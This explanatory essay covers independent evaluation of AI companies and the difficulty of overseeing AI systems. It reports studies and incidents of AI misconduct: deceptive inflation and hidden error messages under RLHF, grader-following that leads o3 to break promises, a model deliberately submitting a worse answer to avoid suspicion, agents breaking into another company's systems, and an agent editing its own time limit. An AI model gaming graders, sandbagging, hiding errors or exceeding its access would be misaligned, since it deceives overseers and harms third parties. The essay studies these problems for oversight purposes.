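| Free model credits | Moderate | Yes | Paying for credits on released models | Fairly low |
| Expertise | High | No, but it can hire METR's staff | Other researchers | Fairly low |
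| Internal records and interviews | Very high | Yes, request by request | None | High |
| Unreleased models | High | Yes | None until release | High |
| Freedom to publish conclusions | Very high | No, under the 2026 assessment's terms | None needed | Low |
| Freedom to publish evidence | High | Yes, unless it is already public | METR's own tests of released models | High |
| Access next year | Very high | Yes | Other companies, but not for judging Anthropic | High |

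METR is most independent of AI companies in its funding. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the AI Security Institute, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. If a company stopped supplying credits, METR could probably afford to buy them.

None of that money provides access to Anthropic's training records. Anthropic said in its announcement that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition better than most overseers do. It can't meet the operational one while its staff use Anthropic's equipment, offices and tools to study Anthropic's data.

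Anthropic also depends on its evaluators, because it needs someone credible to confirm that it keeps its promises. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. Expelling METR the week after a critical report would damage that credibility, so METR probably has more freedom than the table suggests. But a company can put pressure on an evaluator without expelling it. It can decline a few more requests, send more junior staff to interviews, or decide next year that another evaluator has more relevant skills. Acemoglu's auditor was vulnerable to the same kind of excuse.

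### The critics

In September, before METR's assessment appeared, Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that METR couldn't check Anthropic because it was too small, too close to the company and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. He wrote that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

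His strongest point is about authority. The bank supervisors Amodei cited as a precedent can be deferential, as the New York Fed's examiners were, but a bank can't make them leave. METR can only publish what it finds. Its findings since September are some evidence that it is independent, because an evaluator too close to the company would be unlikely to volunteer that a warning threshold might have been crossed. They don't show whether Anthropic could revoke METR's access, since it has not yet tried to.

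In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) traced financial and career links among AI companies, wealthy investors, their charities and the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. Investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asked how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the evaluations.

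The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks many would. He is probably right about how such conflicts look, but their effect on findings is less clear. Many of these charities fund evaluators because they fear AI could cause a catastrophe, so they may prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. An oil company's charity wouldn't normally have that preference.

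*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the forum's 19-page standard for independent evaluation. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR accurately answered "No" because the evaluator didn't yet work there. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have been more open than the standard required.

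Other fields have stricter rules. The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. American heart associations let an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion of a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected by that tie. An AI evaluator considering a job at the company could likewise help read the technical records but take no part in the conclusions. This would add very little burden, and it is hard to see a good argument against it. Australian nursing-home inspectors who hoped for a future job in the industry enforced the rules about as toughly as others, but they weren't necessarily negotiating for jobs with the homes they were inspecting.

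Goodfire is a more unusual case because Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The obvious worry here is that Goodfire might be too harsh, or that OpenAI might withhold information for fear that it would reach Anthropic.

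Bak-Coleman's most basic objection is that no disclosure form can deal with future access. He imagines an evaluator who worries about losing a job offer and the next invitation by writing anything short of a glowing report. Declaring every payment and shareholding would not remove that worry. Suppose an evaluator expects to carry out five more assessments of a company, and thinks a harsh finding raises the chance of exclusion from all of them by 20 percentage points. The evaluator would then expect to lose one assessment, on average, by publishing it. Even an evaluator who sincerely wants to protect the public could decide to soften the wording to keep that access.

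### What the open letter would change

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter answers some of these objections. It asks companies to do five things:

1. Use evaluators who keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
2. Embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
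3. Let evaluators speak directly to the board and publish their findings and evidence, after limited redactions.
4. Refrain from retaliating over unflattering conclusions, with funding arrangements that continue even then.
5. Give evaluators the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR already largely meets the first, second and fifth. The obvious gap is redaction, since Anthropic could remove anything not already public, while the letter allows "a time-limited redaction process" to protect a short list of interests. But one of those interests is intellectual property, which could cover much of what Anthropic removed. The time limit also seems to apply to the process rather than the secrecy, so a company could redact quickly and keep the material hidden permanently. A rule that redacted passages become public after, say, two years would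 help readers more, because details of how to train a model lose commercial value fast.

The letter's most useful request may be for direct access to the board. The board can read the evidence without competitors seeing it and, unlike METR, can order the company to change course. Directors still have a duty to the company, so access to them helps most with dangers that management has overlooked or played down.

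Many of the letter's signatories lead organisations that carry out evaluations, and would benefit if every company had to admit evaluators. They also know the subject better than almost anyone else. The letter acknowledges that embedded evaluation can't meet every need for oversight, and calls for conditions like these to be codified and enforced. Nothing currently obliges companies to accept those conditions. Some evaluators have adopted AEF-1 early, including METR, in a May 2026 report on several companies, but a standard that evaluators adopt doesn't bind the companies they evaluate.

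### Four stronger remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Who pays the evaluator and, if the fund assigns evaluators, who chooses it | The company's control of the evidence |
| Protection from retaliation | The cost to the evaluator of a harsh finding | Quiet reductions in help and access |
| Access required by law | The company's discretion over records and models | What happens after a bad finding |
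| A supervisor with power to stop | The cost to the company of a bad finding or a missing record | The supervisor's need for expertise |

Pooled funding would change little for METR, which already has many donors and takes no fees. It could do more for commercial evaluators, particularly if the fund also assigned them to companies, as in the Gujarat experiment. Because so few organisations can do this work, random assignment might give evaluators tasks outside their expertise, such as a biologist examining a training run. A fund could still choose among three or four suitable evaluators, which is better than letting the company choose.

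It is hard to write a contract that fully protects evaluators from retaliation. The contract can fix the period of access, forbid lawsuits over honest findings, and require a company that ends the arrangement early to publish its reasons, but it can't easily make a busy engineer help the evaluators. The best contract would probably give evaluators a term of several years and let them publish a log of the requests the company refused.

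METR's scores for records and models are so high because access is at the company's discretion. Compulsory access would remove that discretion. Nuclear plants already have to admit resident inspectors. The Homeland Security inspector general's experience suggests that a right of access also needs an outside enforcer and a penalty.

Current law gives evaluators little of this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't require them to give those evaluators access. The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses risks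 a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly concern models on the European market, so it is less clear how far they apply to models that a company uses only for its own research, which were the focus of METR's assessment.

Any new law on access would also have to allow evaluators enough time. Suppose a company had to wait 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. METR's data from Anthropic covered 78 days, so an assessment on that scale would take most of the wait, and an evaluator who had to request a file twice might not finish in time.

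Giving a supervisor the power to block training would make the largest difference, because missing evidence could then stop the company from going ahead. Today, if METR can't see a record, it notes the gap and Anthropic carries on. If a supervisor had to be satisfied before a training run began, the company would have a strong reason to produce the record. But a cautious agency could hold up useful work for months, and a large company that had helped to write the rules might find them easier to meet than a new competitor would. The power also shouldn't go to METR or any other private evaluator, because the public can't hold its donors and staff to account. It would be better for evaluators to gather the evidence and for a public body to decide whether training can begin.

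A public body with all these powers would still need staff who could understand what they were shown. EconoTimes reported that when METR moved in, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to weigh it. Evaluators in that position often have to ask the company's own staff to explain the numbers, and no law can guarantee that the staff will be able to.

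## How AI systems shape what their overseers see

Even an evaluator with access to every file at an AI company would still learn much about a model from the model's own output. The people and weaker models that supervise a strong AI system get at least six kinds of input from it.

| Input from the AI system | What the overseer uses it for | Where else it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Judging what the system knows and can do | Answer keys or experts, for questions somebody has already solved |
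| Explanations | Deciding whether to believe an answer | Independent experts or a second model |
| Written reasoning | Seeing how the system reached a decision | Nothing as easy to read |
| Summaries | Reviewing work that is too long to read | The full logs, given enough time |
| Test code | Checking that a program works | Tests that people write themselves |
| Research help | Designing and running the checks | Human researchers, more slowly |

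Most alternatives to relying on an AI system's account of its work get worse as the system becomes more capable. An answer key covers only questions that somebody has already answered. A reviewer who needs a summary because the log is a million lines long can't check that summary by reading the log.

Training adds a problem that regulators of companies don't have. AI developers use evaluators' verdicts to train the system, so an evaluator who approves a misleading answer also makes similar answers more likely in future.

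These inputs are still informative. The UK government's AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. The paper reports that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, but it identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. For example, models can increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Developers might also switch to models that reason entirely in internal numbers, which would remove the written reasoning that overseers now read, though the experts disagreed about whether this will happen.

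### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out the basic problem for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Latent knowledge here means something that a system has worked out but doesn't report. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate. It works in three steps:

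1. A predictor takes the camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People rate samples of predicted footage, and a model learns to imitate their ratings.
3. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage rates highly.

These steps don't require the diamond to stay in the vault. A plan that swaps it for a fake or tampers with the camera can produce equally good footage. The predictor must have represented the tampering somehow to predict what the camera would show, but the people see only the footage.

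More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favoured them, but they thought a capable enough system might still find plans that fooled every camera at once. They also disliked the idea of adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

Their preferred solution was to ask the system what had happened. Developers could attach a "reporter" that answers questions using the predictor's internal workings, and train it on scenes simple enough for people to know the right answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* reads the predictor's internal representation of where the diamond is and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and reports that.

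Suppose developers train the reporter on 10,000 simple scenes and label them all correctly. A direct translator and a human simulator would both get every scene right. Then a skilled thief replaces the diamond with a perfect copy. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. If the developers had mislabelled 50 of the training scenes, the simulator would reproduce their mistakes and match all 10,000 labels, while the translator would match only 9,950, so training would favour the simulator.

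In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress within a year. Some later results are discouraging. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. One of its examples is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. Nobody measured the sunshine, so developers can't reward the AI directly for being right about it. They can reward correct answers about temperature and rain, but an honest system and one that imitates the evaluation would both earn that reward.

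The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that honest systems are unlikely. It also covers only training that depends on behaviour alone, so it does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which simple detectors recovered correct answers from a model's internal activity when its output was wrong.

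Direct questions may also work better in practice than the vault example suggests. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred what models believed about particular cases from many of their responses, then tested how well a single question about probability could recover those beliefs. For the best models, one answer provided over 90% of the predictive performance of the full method, though weak models did much worse. This is encouraging for ordinary questions, but the comparison tests whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, and a human simulator's outputs could be perfectly consistent while being wrong about the diamond.

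*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, so that developers can later ask it to behave as it would for an ideal evaluator. This would help if the model has learned what better evaluators have in common, but much less if it has only learned to predict the evaluators used in training.

### Rewarding what the evaluator can see

Ordinary training can create the same problem as the vault. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the main model towards outputs the second model scores highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the people choosing see only part of what the system did, a condition called partial observability.

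Suppose two versions of an AI assistant install software, and evaluators score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The honest version succeeds 70% of the time, and its log shows whether each installation worked, so its average score is 0.7. The other version succeeds only 60% of the time but hides its error messages. Its log looks the same whether or not the installation worked, and evaluators who see it think there is a 90% chance that it did. They therefore give this version 0.9, and training favours it over the honest version, which succeeds more often.

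Lang and colleagues separate two kinds of error. Let G be what a run was really worth and V what the evaluator thinks it was worth. When V is higher, the difference is an overestimate, and when G is higher, it is an underestimate. Averaged over many runs,

V = G + overestimate − underestimate

| | True success, G | Average overestimate | Average underestimate | Score, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
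| Assistant that hides errors | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

Every run gets a score of 0.9. That is too high for the 40 failures in every 100 runs, which should get 0, and too low for the 60 successes, which should get 1.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. It occurs when a system increases the average overestimate and gets a higher score than the system that is really best. *Overjustification* occurs when a system reduces the underestimate but does worse work. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting explaining last week's work to an adviser. This would inform the adviser better, but the student could explain the work in 15 minutes and make better use of the remaining time by discussing what to do next.

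They proved that if training picks a system that isn't the best, and the best system doesn't get the top score, the chosen system must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. The result follows from the equation because the chosen system has a higher V and a lower G than the best one, so its overestimate must be higher, its underestimate must be lower, or both.

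This can happen without any intention to deceive. The training procedure compares a score of 0.9 with one of 0.7 and strengthens whatever produced the 0.9. If a system happens to score well while using a setting that discards error messages, it will keep using that setting, as it would any other habit that scored well. Training can thus produce, without a plan, a result similar to that of the prosecutor who deliberately designed a blunt investigation to win convictions.

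Evaluators could protect themselves by being more suspicious. In the example, the honest assistant would score higher if evaluators believed that fewer than 70% of logs without errors came from successful installations. In simulations of a similar installation task, Lang and colleagues found that the system stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

Too much suspicion, though, causes overjustification. In another of the paper's examples, a program prints nothing when it installs correctly. An evaluator who assumes that no output means the assistant skipped the job will push the assistant to produce long, detailed logs that the evaluator doesn't want to read. Grossman's sceptical inspector didn't face this problem because a good plant could prove its grade for free, whereas reading the logs takes up the evaluator's attention.

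When developers interpret feedback, they could also account for what evaluators can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong behaviour. It found the best behaviour in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so evaluators' choices couldn't show how much they disliked the suppression. The method also requires developers to know what evaluators believe when they see a given log, which is much harder with real people than in a simulation.

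### Testing the idea on people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. The models were small even for 2024, and the experiment is now mostly of historical interest, but it measured real people's mistakes.

For one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. This task had two versions, one with a scoring model specific to the task and one with a scoring model based on general human preferences. For the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests. In each task, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after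 RLHF for 250 questions, without knowing which was which.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific scoring | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general scoring | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With task-specific scoring, evaluators did worse than chance. The models' answers had barely improved, but evaluators approved of them more often in all three settings. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after the training than on earlier ones, so laziness doesn't seem to explain the results.

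Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually checked a program with a couple of simple tests, so they trained a model by rewarding it for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read. Some of its faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and cast serious doubt on what it shows about normal training. They reported that the code had cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to fewer than 500. In roughly 87% of cases, the model being trained didn't have enough of the passage to find the right answer. The scoring model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, with none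 of the passage. For the programming task, the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the version with general scoring. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They didn't correct the other two settings or repeat the tests on people.

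The measurements of people's mistakes are probably sound, but the re-examination makes it doubtful that competent developers would produce models like these by accident. It also leaves the cause partly unsettled. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model still didn't learn to get higher scores with worse answers, so some of the original effect must have come from the older model or from other details of the training.

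Because of a mistake in the original code, the scoring model received only an argument from the system it was judging, so it could reward the argument for being persuasive but not for being correct. Training improved the answers when the scoring model could also read the passage.

### Siding with the grader

In more recent training, an automated grader often scores a model's work. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Overseers can't see the difference while the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these two kinds of model apart, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research.

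Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished at all costs. If the copies behave differently in line with what the grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader. The researchers used training documents instead of describing the grader in a prompt because capable models can recognise such a prompt as a test and choose the answer the testers seem to want.

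They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its work. It broke its promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
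| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also grew in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports. In tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the late version again followed the grader more on average than the early one did. The pattern was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two. The model's tendency to follow users over leaders, or leaders over the law, changed comparatively little, so the late version hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

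These versions of o3 came from a training run without safety training, so they don't show how the model that OpenAI released would behave. The strength of the effect also varies between models. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. The cheating training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

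The 9% figure is partly good news, because a model that follows its grader will mostly keep its promises if it thinks the grader rewards honesty. But its good behaviour then depends on what the grader can check. In the vault, such a model would have little reason to report a theft the grader couldn't detect. Good scores on a safety test would also be weaker evidence, because a model that wants the grader's approval has a reason to do well on the test whatever it does elsewhere.

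Højmark and colleagues also collected evidence from other developers' models. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, a model obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Its reasoning revealed this. With Claude Opus 4.8, a detector found internal signs that the model was aware of grading in around 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, including some where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. Overseers who rely on written reasoning can therefore miss some of what influences a model.

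In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems. METR investigated and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

### Using AI to do the checking

AI systems now also supply much of the labour of oversight. METR reported that Anthropic privately estimated AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of just under two. If AI doubles the number of experiments a laboratory runs and the staff stays the same size, each person has half as much time to check each experiment. The laboratory can accept lighter checks, slow down, or give some of the checking to AI.

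Even researchers who study misleading AI rely on AI in their work. Højmark and colleagues used a language model to write about 4,600 documents for each of 24 invented worlds. They checked the descriptions of all 24 worlds by hand, but few teams could write the roughly 110,000 documents themselves. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to estimate how many shortened passages still contained the answer.

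These were sensible uses of AI, and neither model had an obvious way to gain from getting the work wrong. The risk is greater when a model writes the tests for its own successor or reviews code from another copy of itself. The two models may miss the same errors, so the reviewer's approval provides less assurance than it appears to. Researchers hope that methods such as debate between AI systems can make this kind of help more reliable.

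Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* examines what checking AI work involves in practice, using fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Scientists there test AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, on ordinary research jobs. Sometimes an agent appeared to complete a job, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The scientists could tell because they had designed the tasks and examined the agents' records as well as the results.

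Passi and Singh also describe an incident from tests of The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to change the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the finished results might not have known there was a time limit.

One argument is that overseers need to know what the system can do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Companies tend to focus on intervention, by asking users to approve actions and giving them a button to stop the agent. But a user who can't tell what the agent has done won't know when to press the button. The user has formal authority but lacks the information to use it, like an inspector general whose department withholds records the inspector has a right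 to see.

### Losing the ability to check

People may also become worse at checking as they do less of the work themselves. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents.

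Users who oversee AI agents can lose attention or skill, and the two problems need different remedies. Agents ask for permission so often that users start approving requests without reading them carefully, which researchers call approval fatigue. Passi and Singh add that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its user gets used to everything going well. A user who has lost skill may read carefully but no longer know enough to spot the mistake. Shorter shifts could help with fatigue, but they won't restore skills that people have stopped practising.

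The evidence on attention seems stronger. The World Economic Forum's opinion essay *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that an automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55% even when they had the information needed to catch the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced software developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The same assumption about tests misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

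Mitchell and colleagues cite studies linking sustained use of AI with weaker critical thinking and less ability to notice abnormalities. Their position paper draws on other people's research, some of which is only loosely connected to oversight. For example, they cite initial evidence that people who write essays with AI show reduced brain connectivity, but we can infer little from that about whether an engineer can find a fault in a program. People probably lose skills they don't use, but these studies don't provide a good estimate of how quickly AI overseers lose theirs.

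The public can be better off even when reviewers catch a smaller share of mistakes, if the agent makes far fewer of them. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 100 of every 1,000 actions and an alert reviewer catches 90% of them, so 10 get through. If a better agent makes one mistake per 1,000 actions and its bored reviewer catches only 10% of such mistakes, an average of 0.9 get through.

This reassurance holds only if the remaining mistakes are no more harmful than the earlier ones. If training has removed only the mistakes that evaluators notice, the few that remain will be the hardest to catch. A single serious mistake could also outweigh many small improvements.

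Practice without AI is the most obvious remedy. The World Economic Forum essay points out that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot, and suggests formally requiring similar practice for people who review AI work. In Emerson's terms, this would keep another supplier of expertise available. It would also take working hours that companies in a race may not want to give up. Regulators have a related problem. According to the essay, the European Union's AI Office has to get much of its expertise from the companies it regulates.

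Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop between tired overseers and training. Developers often train models on people's feedback. If some of that feedback comes from users who approve requests out of habit, the model will earn rewards for work nobody has really checked.

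## Do the overseers of AI have means that human overseers lack?

The developer of an AI system can train it, copy it, test it thousands of times, examine its internal workings and make another system argue against it, which no inspector can do to a company. These powers could make up for some of what overseers lose when a system knows more than they do. How much they lose depends partly on whether cleverer agents are harder to control, which people disagree about.

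### Are cleverer agents harder to control?

Economists use principal-agent theory to study a principal who relies on an agent without seeing everything the agent knows and does. Tirole's model of a supervisor who can hide evidence is part of this tradition. The agent can often use its hidden knowledge to earn more than the minimum it would accept for the job, and economists call the extra "agency rent".

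In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economic research on agency problems gives little support to fears of an AI catastrophe. Agents in its models are usually perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely clever, yet they still tend to earn modest rents. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when they are hard to replace, can easily coordinate, or get results that depend heavily on luck. They haven't found that cleverer agents are harder to manage, other things being equal. Hanson suspected that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers would do better with abler ones.

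He was replying to Paul Christiano, who had described two routes to disaster in *What failure looks like*. In the first, AI gets much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than those that are hard to measure. A police force that relies on AI to reduce reported crime might end up suppressing complaints. In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence, because wanting influence gives them a good reason to perform well in training. Such systems would be useful and look harmless until they no longer needed to. Christiano imagined leaders who keep their "nominal authority" but discover that automated armies and bureaucracies no longer follow their orders.

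The economic models can't settle this dispute, because most of them rule out by assumption what Christiano worried about. In these models, the principal is nearly always at least as rational as the agent, knows every action the agent could take, and can rely on someone to enforce the contract. Suppose a principal pays an agent to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the agent knows of a chemical reaction that would remove it but poison everyone. A principal who has never heard of the reaction may end up paying for it. Economists can easily model this, but the bad result follows directly from assuming the principal is ignorant, so the model doesn't help anyone judge how likely such ignorance is.

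Christiano has also explained that his story doesn't need unusually large rents. Suppose AI raises a society's yearly output from 100 to 1,000, and the share that AI systems control rises from 5% to 30%. The amount people control grows from 95 to 700, so they are much richer. But AI systems now control 300 a year, and the harm comes later if they use it in a conflict with people. Principal-agent models measure how much the agent gains but don't cover how it later uses those gains.

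Hanson is probably right that cleverness alone isn't the problem. But his young monarch can call on rival ministers, judges and relatives who are as clever as any minister and can explain what a bad one is doing. People overseeing an AI system cleverer than all of them need a substitute for that help.

### Tools that regulators don't have

A regulator can reward or punish a company, but a developer can use training to change what an AI system tends to do. In the earlier example of a supervisor facing both bribes and threats, the principal had to pay 110 for the truth, which might be too expensive. A developer can raise a training reward from 110 to 110,000 without spending more. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) showed that if rewards cost nothing and have no limit, a developer could in theory get any behaviour it wanted from several AI systems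 by scoring what each reports about the others. The result requires the systems to hold suitably different beliefs about one another, and they present it as a benchmark. In practice, training can also reward whatever fools the evaluators, so the developer still needs good evidence to use this power well.

Developers can get some of that evidence by hiding questions with known answers among a system's ordinary work, much as the researchers in Gujarat back-checked a random share of pollution readings. Suppose one task in twenty has a known answer, and the system cheats on a tenth of its tasks. After 100 tasks, the developer has a 41% chance of having caught it. After 1,000 tasks, which a developer can run in an afternoon, the chance is over 99%. The method has the same limits as any answer key, and it fails if the system can tell the planted tasks from the real ones, as Volkswagen's software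 could tell emissions tests from ordinary driving.

A system might also do badly on tests on purpose, to seem less capable than it is. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a system can hide an ability but can't fake one. The value of testing then depends on whether abler systems tend to be better or worse aligned. If they tend to be better aligned, a developer can offer more freedom to systems that prove their ability, and in the model it does as well as if it had known everything from the start. If they tend to be worse aligned, testing doesn't help the developer decide how much freedom to give, and it should give all systems the same limited permissions.

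An AI developer can give a thousand copies of a system the same job, tell half of them that someone will check the work, and compare the results. Bank supervisors have no equivalent, because they can't rerun a bank's last ten years with one detail changed. Developers can also keep old systems and examine them again with better methods. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, recommends saving old models for this purpose, along with the conditions they worked in. The group found some evidence in Anthropic's published documentation that newer audits uncover more misbehaviour in the same model. That is a good reason to repeat audits, but it also means that the earlier ones missed some misbehaviour.

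Copying has mixed effects on the factors in Hanson's list. A system that a developer can copy is easy to replace, which should weaken its position. But copies of one system can probably coordinate easily.

Developers can also look inside a system, since they have every number in it. Detectors have found signs of grading awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, for example. Like the CIA's old cables, such evidence is valuable because it wasn't produced to persuade an overseer. But researchers understand only some of what the numbers represent. If developers trained a system until the detectors stopped firing, they might get a system with better habits, or one whose bad habits the detectors miss.

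All of these tools belong to the developer. A public regulator or an outside evaluator can use them only if the developer helps or a law compels it to. The tools can make the developer less dependent on what its AI system reports, but outsiders remain as dependent on the developer as before.

### Setting two systems against each other

A developer can also give the overseer a second adviser that gains by exposing the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with these rules:

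1. Two AI systems see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge decides which one gave the most useful, true information.
4. One system's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

If one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali, the first might point out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second might reply that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each system raises the most damaging objection it can find. Irving and colleagues based their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but said that only experiments could show where this is true.

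They also proved a theorem about an idealised version in which the judge is a computer program limited to fairly quick calculations. If one AI system gives this judge an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class that computer scientists call NP. With a debate between two perfect players, the judge can handle a class called PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took.

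The proof uses the fact that every question in PSPACE is equivalent to asking who wins some game. Call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice says that the answer to question q is yes, and the final check by the judge, H, is easy. The answer really is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

If the answer is yes, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge accepts. If the answer is no, Bob always has a reply that eventually defeats her. The full set of possible debates may be too large for anyone to examine, but perfect players go directly to the relevant part. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go masters is better by watching them play and counting the score at the end.

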